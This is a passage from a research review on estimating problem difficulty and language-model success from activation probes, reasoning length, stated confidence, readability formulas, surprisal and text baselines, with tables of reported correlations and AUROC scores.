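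The decline on AMC is better established. The test set has 2,975 problems, including nearly 500 failures at high effort, so chance variation in the test set is unlikely to explain a drop of 0.10. Probes for the success rate on the same problems also got worse, with their correlation falling from 0.58 to 0.40.

One possible explanation is that a model that solves more problems leaves the probe fewer failures to learn from. The AMC probes trained on only 640 problems. If those had the same failure rate as the test set, they included about 250 failures at low effort and about 100 at high effort. The MATH probes trained on 6,000 problems, with roughly 480 failures even at high effort, and their scores held steady. The results on programming problems also fit this explanation. Between low and high effort, the share GPT-OSS-20B solved within five attempts rose only from 77% to 79%, and the probe's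 AUROC barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.69. If longer reasoning itself hid the signal, the probe should have done worse there too, although 341 test problems are too few to rule out a modest decline. A simple check would be to train the low-effort AMC probe on a sample with only 100 failures.

Having only five attempts per problem makes this worse, because success rates are hardest to tell apart with so few attempts when the model rarely fails. If the model fails one problem 5% of the time and another 15% of the time, there is about a one-in-three chance that both will get a perfect score. High effort lowers the failure rate on many problems to around these levels. The noise affects the success-rate probes most, since a majority vote over five attempts is fairly stable when failures are rare.

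Alternatively, the signal may survive in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest this because a small neural network scored 0.76 on average at high effort, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. But the improvement comes entirely from the two AIME failures. On MATH and GSM8K the network did worse than the linear probe, and for success rates on AMC it scored 0.11 against 0.40. (The study's figures for majority-vote success on AMC are identical for both kinds of probe, which looks like a copying error.) The network's poor scores don't exclude a non-linear signal, since a neural network trained on a few hundred problems can easily fit noise, but they give no good reason to believe in one either.

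The last explanation is that the outcome isn't yet settled when the model has only read the question. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B may write thousands of words before it answers, and whether it finds the right approach may depend on which words it happens to choose. This randomness limits any prediction of a single attempt, though not of the success rate over many attempts. But that rate may also depend on steps the model hasn't yet worked through. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this idea some support, because probes that read activations after a solution were better calibrated through most of the network than probes that read them before it. However, the later probes could also have used clues in the finished solution, such as its length and any signs of confusion.

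Scarce failures and noisy labels are the best supported of these explanations, and an unsettled outcome probably also contributes. The flat result on MATH is evidence against a general rule that longer reasoning removes the signal.

### Reasoning length and working time

An overseer without access to activations can still see how much a model writes. On the AMC problems, GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students found harder, and the correlation was stronger at higher effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that length tracks difficulty for humans rather than the model's uncertainty, because the model wrote at length even on problems that looked hard but that it could reliably solve.

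That is too strong if it means that length gives no warning of failure. In the same data, problems with longer outputs had lower success rates, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that longer solutions were wrong more often. Length still gives some warning, but a less specific one as models improve, because more of the long solutions to hard-looking problems are correct.

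Working time is even harder to interpret for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. *AgentTime* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped after about thirty minutes on programming tasks, almost regardless of their complexity. Anthropic's Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes, and its time varied more with the task. A three-hour run by Opus 5 might therefore suggest a hard task, but a thirty-minute run by GPT-5.6 Sol is little evidence of how hard the task was.

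In *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), the time that four models spent on tasks reflected the stated deadline at least as much as the difficulty of the work. The study gave agents 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, then repeated the tasks with limits as short as 1/128 of the original. Claude Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% of its allotted time whatever the limit was, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used nearly all of theirs. On an aircraft design task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher out of 100 when told it had eight hours instead of four, although most of its runs still finished within four hours.

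### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a model's estimate of its own chances is to ask. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and more capable models were generally no better, although Claude models showed an improving trend.

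A second experiment tested whether these estimates affect what models do. Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for solving a task and cost $1 for failing it, and chose tasks so that the model could solve about half. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and made almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half and earned a profit, mostly by becoming more cautious, since it did not get better at telling good contracts from bad ones. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated chances of success. Those stated chances therefore seem to reflect something that guides the models' decisions, even if they are too high.

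Agents are overconfident as well. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked a second copy of the same model to inspect each finished attempt and estimate the chance that it was correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, estimate its chance on each, and then try to settle them.

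| Model | Task | Average stated chance | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software, after the work | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software, after the work | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software, after the work | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures, before the work | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

On the software tasks, the models' estimates after seeing the finished work were hardly better than guesses at telling good work from bad. Estimates made beforehand, from only the task and the existing code, did slightly better for all three models, at 0.53 to 0.64. With 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance, but it is still surprising that seeing the finished work didn't help. The researchers suspect that a plausible-looking solution raises the model's confidence.

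The conjectures show how a badly calibrated estimate can be useful. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance of settling, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do better to start with the first group, but without expecting three quarters of them to be settled. The AUROC of 0.71 is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of which shared a method. The model also discarded any problem it rated below 50%, which removed the cases that should have been easiest to rank.

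Newer models still overestimate how well they will do. Cole and colleagues asked fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, to forecast how each of their engineering runs would score on unseen test cases. All fourteen forecast too high, by 21 points on average, and their 80% confidence intervals contained the true score only 55% of the time. The forecasts were still somewhat useful for choosing between attempts at a task. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight achieved 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought.

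Overconfidence by itself is easy to correct. Platt scaling reduced the average gap between GPT-5.2-Codex's stated chances and its actual success rate from 42 percentage points to 1. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates would not be much more informative than giving every task a 35% chance when 35% of tasks succeed, which is also well calibrated.

Training can also improve the ranking. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter agent for stating a confidence at each step that matched whether the attempt eventually succeeded. Across three simulated environments, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. A predictor that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79–0.86, so part of the gain came from tracking how far along the attempt was. Further tests showed that the agent had mainly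 learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail.

### Probes against stated confidence

Probes usually do better than stated confidence when researchers compare the two on the same questions. The correctness direction beat stated confidence in most of the factual comparisons above. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found that probes did better in all three domains it covers, with AUROC gains of 0.09 to 0.15 in some. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), reasoning models stated too much confidence on factual questions, while a linear probe at the end of their reasoning was far better calibrated.

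As with human difficulty, some of the probes' advantage may come from their training examples, which a model that is simply asked for its confidence does not have. The calibration results are less impressive than they look, because Platt scaling alone can greatly improve the calibration of stated confidence. The gains in ranking are harder to dismiss, but a fair comparison would train the model to state its confidence using the same examples as the probe.

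A model's stated confidence may also reflect its decision to answer more than its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models that could either commit to an answer or abstain. In 14 of 16 comparisons, their stated confidence was more closely related to that choice than to whether the answer was correct. The choice typically accounted for about 25% of the variation in confidence, while correctness accounted for about 6%.

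There is some evidence of this split inside models. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction a linear probe uses to predict accuracy is nearly at right angles to the direction behind stated confidence. If stated confidence came directly from the signal the probe reads, the two directions should be roughly the same. The angle is not conclusive, because different directions can give similar predictions when the activations they use are correlated. Still, it fits with the weak rankings that models give in words, and it suggests an overseer should not treat a probe's score and a model's stated confidence as two readings of the same estimate.

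## The view that text and word probabilities are enough

Researchers predicted difficulty from text for decades before anyone trained a probe on a language model. Readability formulas use word and sentence length. Surprisal uses the probabilities a language model gives to words, and can be computed without access to the activations. If measures like these could rank problems about as well as probes do, there would be little reason to think that models represent difficulty as such. They have been good at predicting how people read, but much worse at predicting which questions people or models will get wrong.

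### Readability formulas

The best-known formulas come from Rudolf Flesch, an advocate of plain English, and J. Peter Kincaid, a psychologist whose team developed a version for the US Navy in 1975. Both use the average number of words per sentence (W) and the average number of syllables per word (S):

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015W − 84.6S

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39W + 11.8S − 15.59

Reading Ease scores mostly fall between 0 and 100, and easier texts score higher. The Flesch-Kincaid grade is the estimated US school grade a reader needs to have reached to understand the text.

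Psychologists have used "The horse raced past the barn fell" since 1970 as an example of a sentence that is easy to misread. It has seven words of one syllable each, so W is 7 and S is 1. Its Reading Ease is 206.835 − 7.105 − 84.6, or about 115, and its grade is 2.73 + 11.8 − 15.59, or about −1. These scores imply that a child who hasn't started school could read it, yet many adults have to read it twice. They take "raced" as the main verb, and "fell" makes no sense until they realise that somebody raced the horse past the barn. The formulas are meant for longer passages, but a page of such sentences would get the same scores.

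The Dale-Chall formula replaces syllable counts with a list of 3,000 words that groups of American fourth-graders could reliably understand. It counts any word not on the list as difficult and combines the share of difficult words with average sentence length. This handles short, rare words better than counting syllables does. For example, "quark" has only one syllable but counts as difficult.

All three formulas are based on comprehension tests. Flesch, and later Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall, used passages from children's reading tests and chose the weights that best predicted the grade at which pupils could answer a fixed share of the questions. Kincaid's team tested 531 sailors on 18 passages from Navy training manuals.

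The standard objection to readability formulas is that they measure wording, not ideas. Long words and sentences tend to occur in texts about complicated subjects, so they predict comprehension without being the main cause of difficulty. A writer can improve a passage's score by splitting a sentence in two, even if the idea remains just as hard. Shuffling the words within each sentence makes a passage unreadable but doesn't change its score.

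### Surprisal and reading time

Surprisal takes account of context, which readability formulas ignore. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) measures it in bits, using logarithms to base 2. After "The children went outside to", for example, the word "play" might have a probability of 1/2, and so a surprisal of 1 bit, while "vote" might have a probability of 1/1,024, and so a surprisal of 10 bits.

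In 2001 the linguist John Hale proposed that the effort of processing a word depends on its surprisal, and in 2008 Roger Levy gave the idea a more general basis. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, set out the reasoning behind both versions. In Hale's, the reader keeps track of every grammatical structure that fits the words so far, each with its own probability, and a new word rules some of them out. The surprisal of the word is

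log₂(total probability of structures that fit before the word / total probability of those that still fit after it).

Suppose that after "The horse raced past the barn", a reader gives 99% of the probability to structures with "raced" as the main verb. The next word, "fell", rules these out. If it also fits only a tenth of the remaining 1%, a thousandth of the original probability is left, and the surprisal is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Reading time should rise with surprisal because the reader has to discard more of what they expected.

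Levy showed that a word's surprisal also equals the change in the reader's beliefs about the sentence's structure, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This result doesn't depend on a particular grammar. The difficulty of processing a word depends on those beliefs only through the word's probability, so researchers can use a language model with no explicit grammar as a stand-in for the reader.

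The logarithm makes the theory testable because it implies that a drop in probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 should slow readers as much as a drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, although the second drop is a hundred times smaller in absolute terms. Researchers used to estimate these probabilities by asking people to guess the next word, but a word that one person in 10,000 would guess will almost never come up in a sample of a few hundred. A language model can estimate the probability of such a rare word.

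In 2013 Nathaniel Smith and Levy tested this prediction on eye-tracking data and self-paced reading times. For the self-paced data, 35 people read passages of written American English, pressing a button to reveal each word. Smith and Levy used a statistical method that did not assume a particular curve, and found that reading time followed the logarithm of a word's probability over six orders of magnitude.

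Larger studies have found similar results. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) reports that Wilcox and colleagues (2023) found that surprisal predicted reading times in eleven languages, on data they had not used to fit the relationship. Shain and colleagues (2024) found the same logarithmic relation in more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets, and surprisal from language models predicted reading times better than probabilities based on people's guesses.

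The effect is consistent but small for any single word. Riccio and Maturo tested ten models on eight sets of English reading times, and adding a word's surprisal improved the predictions in 79 of the 80 combinations. Their baseline used word length, word frequency and how often each word follows the one before it. On average, adding surprisal made the observed reading times about 0.6% more probable than under the baseline alone.

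How well surprisal predicts people's reading times also depends on what the model has in its context. Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, found that surprisal computed without the first reading in context still predicted reading times when people read a text for the second time. But when the researchers included the first reading in the model's context, surprisal fell almost to zero and no longer predicted reading times. The model could copy the earlier text from its context, while people remember only some of what they read.

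### Larger models and misleading sentences

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that better language models gave worse estimates of what readers expect. They compared 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on two sets of reading times. One set came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace, and the other from 10 people who read 67 newspaper editorials while a device tracked their eyes. The smallest model in each family fitted the reading times best, and the fit got worse with each increase in size.

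The larger models gave too little surprisal to nouns and adjectives, including people's names. Oh and Schuler attribute this to the amount of text the models have learned from, which lets them predict names and specialised terms that few readers could. Similarly, most models in the study by Li and colleagues could answer even the medical exam questions that students found hardest. As models learn more than people know, their word probabilities become a worse guide to what people find easy.

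Surprisal also underpredicts how much readers slow down on garden-path sentences, such as the one about the horse, which lead them towards a wrong interpretation. Huang and colleagues (2024) collected reading times for pairs of sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" and "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm". Between 220 and 440 people read each sentence. Only the first version misleads readers, so the difference in reading time at and just after "remained" measures how much being misled slows them down. This slowdown can be predicted from surprisal by using the number of milliseconds that each bit adds in ordinary sentences. According to Yoshida and colleagues, the prediction was only a tenth to a thirtieth of the real slowdown.

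Either the models' probabilities differ from readers' expectations, or rebuilding the sentence takes readers extra time that surprisal doesn't account for. Yoshida and colleagues tested the first explanation by training GPT-2 models further on reading times. They tested the models on garden-path sentences with different ambiguous verbs and critical words. Before this training, the smallest model accounted for 7% to 19% of the slowdown on the word after the critical one, depending on the type of sentence. Afterwards it accounted for 73% to 83%. It also predicted reading times for ordinary text better.

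This proves that word probabilities can reproduce most of the garden-path effect. It is weaker evidence that they explain the effect, because the researchers fitted the probabilities to human reading times, much as they might have fitted a probe. The model also became worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each step, rose from 53 to 80 on one set of stories. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that with no limits on training, surprisal theory might fit almost any result. But the same method reproduced at most 22% of the slowdown on a type of sentence whose difficulty most researchers attribute to memory, which suggests that there are some limits.

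Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, favour the second explanation. Their measure tracks how much a word changes the probabilities of different sentence structures, and leaves out the probability of the word itself. It fits garden-path reading times better than surprisal does. Hale first proposed surprisal theory.

### Word probabilities from earlier layers

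The findings on model size all use probabilities from the model's final output. The logit lens instead applies the model's final step directly to the activations at an earlier layer, which gives the next-word probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. A variant, the tuned lens, first applies a correction trained for each layer.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, applied the logit lens to 21 models and the tuned lens to 14 of them, and compared the results with 15 sets of human data. Surprisal from earlier layers usually fitted reading times better than surprisal from the last layers. For self-paced reading of the stories in Oh and Schuler's study, logit-lens surprisal from layers 20% to 40% of the way through the models improved the fit more than three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. With the tuned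 lens, it improved the fit more than twice as much. Larger models also no longer looked worse, since at their best layers they generally matched or beat smaller ones.

The best layer depended on what people were doing. On the same stories, later layers were better for the Maze task, in which people choose between two possible next words. Later layers also tended to better fit the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that people use less of the context in quick reading than in these slower responses.

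Choosing the best layer after seeing the results favours larger models, since they have more layers to choose from. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On several sets of reading times, around 80% of the internal layers in many of the larger models beat the best final-layer score from any model in the same family. The results are less clear outside English. In tests on 13 languages, an earlier layer beat the final one in 55 of 66 cases, but larger models still fitted worse in several languages.

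These results show that a model's earlier layers can predict human reading better than its final output does, but they don't show that the model represents how hard a word is for people. In the same study, surprisal from early layers was closer to that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the one before. Early layers may fit human reading better simply because they have not yet made full use of the context.

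*Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes a follow-up in which shallower layers did better on natural reading and deeper layers on sentences with difficult grammar. The best layer may therefore depend on the material as well as the measure.

Riccio and Maturo tested whether it matters when a model settles on its prediction. They compute a word's surprisal at every layer and take the average depth at which it changes, giving larger changes more weight:

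D = Σ vᵢ|sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ|sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|.

Here sᵢ is the surprisal after layer i, and vᵢ is the depth of that step on a scale from 0 to 1. In a four-layer model, for example, two words might both start with a surprisal of 12 bits. The first word's surprisal is 6, 4, 4 and 4 bits after successive layers, and the second's is 12, 12, 10 and 4. Both end at 4 bits, but D is 0.19 for the first word and 0.81 for the second.

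People read words with a high D more slowly than equally surprising words with a low D. D improved predictions of reading time about 2% as much as surprisal did, and this improvement varied so much between reading-time datasets that it may not appear in a new one. How a prediction develops seems to contain some information about word-level difficulty, but the final probability contains far more.

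For reading times, word probabilities capture much of what a linear probe can find. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) compared surprisal with linear regressions trained on each layer's activations to predict how long people looked at each word in five languages. In English, probes on early layers tended to beat surprisal at predicting the length of the first look at a word. For the total time spent on a word, including later looks back, surprisal was often as good or better, although it is a single number and the probes used hundreds or thousands. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, surprisal and similar single-number measures often matched or beat the probes.

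### Easy to read, hard to solve

An overseer doesn't need to know how hard a mathematics problem is to read. Measures of difficulty differ in the unit they score, the outcome they predict and the access to the model they require.

| Measure | Unit | What it predicts | Hard for whom | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability formula | Passage | Comprehension | Readers | The text |
| Surprisal | Word | Reading time | Readers | The model's word probabilities |
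| Surprisal from earlier layers | Word | Reading time | Readers | Activations and the model's output weights |
| Probe for human difficulty | Problem | Students' or contestants' results | People solving it | Activations and labelled problems |
| Probe for model difficulty | Problem | Success rate | One model | Activations and that model's results |

Some questions, like the 16-by-16 grid problem, are easy by the first two measures but very hard to answer. "Is each even number above two the sum of two primes?" has 11 words and 14 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 3.7, meaning an average nine-year-old should be able to read it. Christian Goldbach raised the question in 1742, and mathematicians failed to answer it for more than 250 years. Conversely, a long story problem about a family's shopping may take a while to read and contain unexpected words but require only one subtraction.

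Averaging surprisal over a problem's text doesn't fix this, because the difficulty usually lies in the solution, which the text doesn't include. Surprisal does predict reading times, but that can't explain why the predictions of probes for students' results on contest problems correlate above 0.8 with the actual results.

The failure of readability formulas to predict how difficult problems are is weak evidence that models represent difficulty, because other methods may still predict it from text alone. A classifier trained on problems labelled by difficulty could learn from the same clues that probes may rely on, such as topic, notation and contest style.

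### Candidate answers as a measure of difficulty

Some recent methods estimate the difficulty of whole questions from what a model writes. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, call theirs Q-DAPS. They ask a model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, for up to 20 wrong answers to a question and a plausibility score from 0 to 100 for each. For the capital of China, Shanghai should score higher than Shenzhen. They lower the scores of answers with popular Wikipedia pages, because models tend to list famous names first. They then divide each score by the total, so that the results pᵢ add up to 1, and compute

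difficulty = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ N,

where N is the number of wrong answers. The top of the fraction is entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread. Four answers with scores of 80, 10, 5 and 5 give a difficulty of 0.51. Four equal scores give the maximum of 1.

The idea is that a question is hard when many wrong answers are about equally tempting, which is measured by the entropy of their plausibility scores. Oddly, only the spread of the scores matters, so four absurd answers with scores of 5 each give the same difficulty as four convincing ones with scores of 90. Even so, entropy worked better than average plausibility in the researchers' tests.

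They tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They split the questions at the median estimated difficulty and had ten models answer both halves. The table shows average accuracy on the easier half minus average accuracy on the harder half, divided by the standard deviation of accuracy across models. A negative number means the models did better on the supposedly harder half.

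| Estimator | MuSiQue | QASC | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | −0.54 | 0.15 | −0.42 | −0.27 |
| Asking Llama 3.3 70B to rate difficulty | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B's uncertainty about the correct answer | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Q-DAPS without the correct answer | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Q-DAPS with the correct answer | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

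The Flesch-Kincaid grade tended to be higher for easier questions on three of the four datasets. Longer questions may have been easier because they gave more clues. The model's uncertainty about the correct answer, calculated from its word probabilities, predicted difficulty better, but Q-DAPS predicted it best. The version relevant to an overseer is the one that doesn't use the correct answer, since someone who has the answer can check the model's response against it.

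These figures may make the method look somewhat better than it is. Mozafari and colleagues chose the strength of the popularity adjustment and the number of wrong answers from about 2,000 combinations, possibly using the test questions. The scores are also based on averages over large groups, so they can't be compared with a probe's correlation on individual problems.

Six volunteers answered 240 of the questions in multiple-choice form, and all six did better on the questions that Q-DAPS rated as easy. However, the wrong options came from the lists of answers that Q-DAPS had used to compute difficulty. A question with several equally tempting wrong answers got both a high difficulty score and a harder set of options, so the test's design produced some of the agreement. When the volunteers judged whether each question was easy or hard, they agreed with Q-DAPS about 70% of the time, compared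 with 50% for guessing.

Q-DAPS shows that an overseer can estimate difficulty without access to activations. It doesn't show that the wording of a question is enough, because the plausibility scores depend on what the model has learned. If the model represents difficulty internally, that representation could influence the scores. The method is also hard to apply to proofs or long programming tasks, which have no short list of possible answers.

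### Word probabilities in solutions to mathematics problems

Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026), in *How Hard is Math?*, looked for signs of difficulty in the solutions models write. They gave six models 1,000 problems from each of two contest mathematics collections, HARP and Omni-MATH, for which experts had set the difficulty levels. They recorded the length of each solution and the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment as it wrote.

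Harder problems tended to have longer solutions, and their least probable word tended to be less probable. The clearest correlations were about 0.35 to 0.40. The average probability of the words explained no more than 1.5% of the variation in difficulty ratings. A long solution can contain hundreds of routine words for each uncertain step, which would hide any signal in the average. The least probable word avoids that problem, but a longer solution has more chances to include an improbable word.

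Together, that word's probability and the lengths of the problem and solution explained 20% of the variation on HARP and 18% on Omni-MATH, equivalent to a correlation of a little over 0.4. Probes achieve about twice that correlation with students' results on AMC problems, but the comparison is rough because the problems and labels differ.

Helzerman and colleagues also trained ModernBERT, a small language model often used for classification, to predict a problem's difficulty level from the problem and a human-written solution. On new problems from the collection it was trained on, it chose the exact level 42% to 57% of the time and was within one level about 90% of the time. When they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other, using equal numbers of problems from six levels, it chose the exact level only 29% to 37% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Much of what it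 learned was evidently specific to the collection it was trained on.

None of these signals worked well on the hardest problems. The researchers collected 360 problems from the Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, along with the contestants' scores. The experts' ratings correlated strongly with those scores, with a magnitude of 0.80. Solution length and the lowest word probability had correlations below 0.10 with the ratings, and the models' accuracy was about the same at all three difficulty levels. ModernBERT, trained on other problems from those levels, chose the right level 31% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

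The narrow range of levels makes a strong correlation harder to find, but one still appeared for the human scores. The six models were also fairly weak, and none was a reasoning model, so stronger systems might show a clearer pattern. With models like these, an overseer could use solution length and word probabilities to separate routine contest problems from olympiad ones, but not to identify which problems in an already difficult set people would find hardest.

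## Whether probes read more than the wording of the question

Before a language model starts to answer, its activations depend only on the text it has read and its weights. A probe can therefore use any property of the question that correlates with difficulty, such as its topic, even if the model has not assessed difficulty.

A probe's high score therefore means little until it is compared with the score of a predictor that uses the question's text but not this model's activations. The outcome of that comparison depends heavily on how good the other predictor is.

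### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. A probe for grammar, for example, could learn that the activations for "walk" go with the label "verb" without using anything the model has computed about the sentence. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, kept the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe on this "control task". A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones, so a probe that scores 97% on real labels and 70% on random ones has a selectivity of 27 points. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

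However, selectivity can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones. Those scores would make it less selective than methods that other tests suggested were worse. Some of the success on a control task may come from the activations rather than from memorising, because activations identify the word and the word determines its random label.

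Control tasks are less informative about difficulty than about properties of words. The same words appear in the training and test sets, but a test question normally doesn't appear in the training set, so a probe trained on shuffled difficulty labels should score at chance on the test, and if it doesn't, something is wrong. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probes trained on shuffled labels picked the best of several finished answers 33% to 42% of the time, when chance was 28%, and the cause is unknown. One probe trained on the real labels scored 40%, only 6 points above its own control.

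Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the topic, so a probe that relied entirely on topic would pass this test. A better control preserves the link between the labels and the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying a state from a model's reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was still 0.26 to 0.28 higher on average than the control probes', a gap that position can't explain. An equivalent control for difficulty would shuffle labels among problems on the same topic from the same contest.

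### The best of many layers

Choosing the best layer can by itself give a probe an advantage over a text baseline, which has no layers to choose from. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70% at each of 29 layers, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 74% on average. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are correlated.

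*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines. Tests with shuffled labels showed that an advantage of about one percentage point is not evidence of a real signal. Lugoloobi and colleagues avoided this selection bias in their February 2026 study by using a separate test set.

### Word counts and question length

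That study's main text baseline uses TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It represents a problem by the words in it, ignoring their order, and gives each word the weight

count in this problem × log(number of problems / number of problems with the word).

In a set of 640 problems, a word that appears in ten of them gets a weight of ln 64, or about 4.2, each time it occurs, while a word that appears in half of them gets ln 2, or about 0.7. A ridge regression then learns which words are associated with difficulty. The other baseline uses only the number of words in the problem.

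The table shows Spearman correlations on the AMC contest problems.

| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: TF-IDF | Model's success rate: probe | Model's success rate: TF-IDF | Model's success rate: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
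| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

For human difficulty, length reaches a correlation of only 0.15, but word counts reach 0.72, compared with 0.85 for the probe. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a correlation of 0.72 means picking the harder of two problems about 76% of the time, compared with 83% for 0.85. The probe's lead over word counts is 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and larger, 0.15 to 0.19, for the model's success rate, which probes predict less well.

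Probes don't always predict success better than question length does. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length predicted success on single attempts at mathematics problems with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe.

These results show that probes usually pick up more than word counts, but TF-IDF is a weak baseline. It has to learn which words matter from only 640 problems, and it treats "tetrahedron" and "pyramid" as unrelated. The language model had already learned such things from a vast amount of text before the probe was trained. The probe may therefore do better because the model's activations capture more of the question's meaning, even if they contain no estimate of its difficulty.

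### Factual questions and refusals

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a somewhat more capable text model, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. The encoder turns each question into a list of numbers, and a classifier used those numbers to predict which questions Llama-3-8B would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

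Some of the classifier's success comes from flaws in the datasets. For one question about Daniel Bernoulli's field, the only accepted answer is "physics", so "mathematics" counts as an error, and a classifier can learn that answers to questions of this kind tend to be marked wrong. Questions with two options are easier to guess. Models may also be better at some subjects than others.

On the ParaRel dataset, a neural-network probe on Llama's activations scored 0.89 and the small encoder scored 0.83. When the test questions came from subjects absent from the training set, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.58. The probe's lead doubled, so it seems to use information that carries over to new subjects better than the encoder's shortcuts do. But, as with the questions about birth years, that information could be how famous a person or place is.

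Kazei's study separates wrong answers into refusals and confabulations, which are confident but false answers. It used 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, many of them about events after the models' training data ended. The strongest text baseline also used each question's subject and whether it was well known, obscure or too recent, which makes it a demanding comparison for a probe.

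Activations added 2.4 percentage points of accuracy in predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B answers correctly over all questions, and 3.0 points on the older questions. On obscure facts, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the baseline. All three differences are within the variation between test folds. Activations helped more in telling refusals from confabulations, adding 7.4 points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B.

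Kazei argues that this contrast is to be expected. The model itself decides whether to refuse, and that decision has to be present in the activations that produce the first word. The correctness of an answer also depends on the world, and the model can answer without representing whether the answer is correct.

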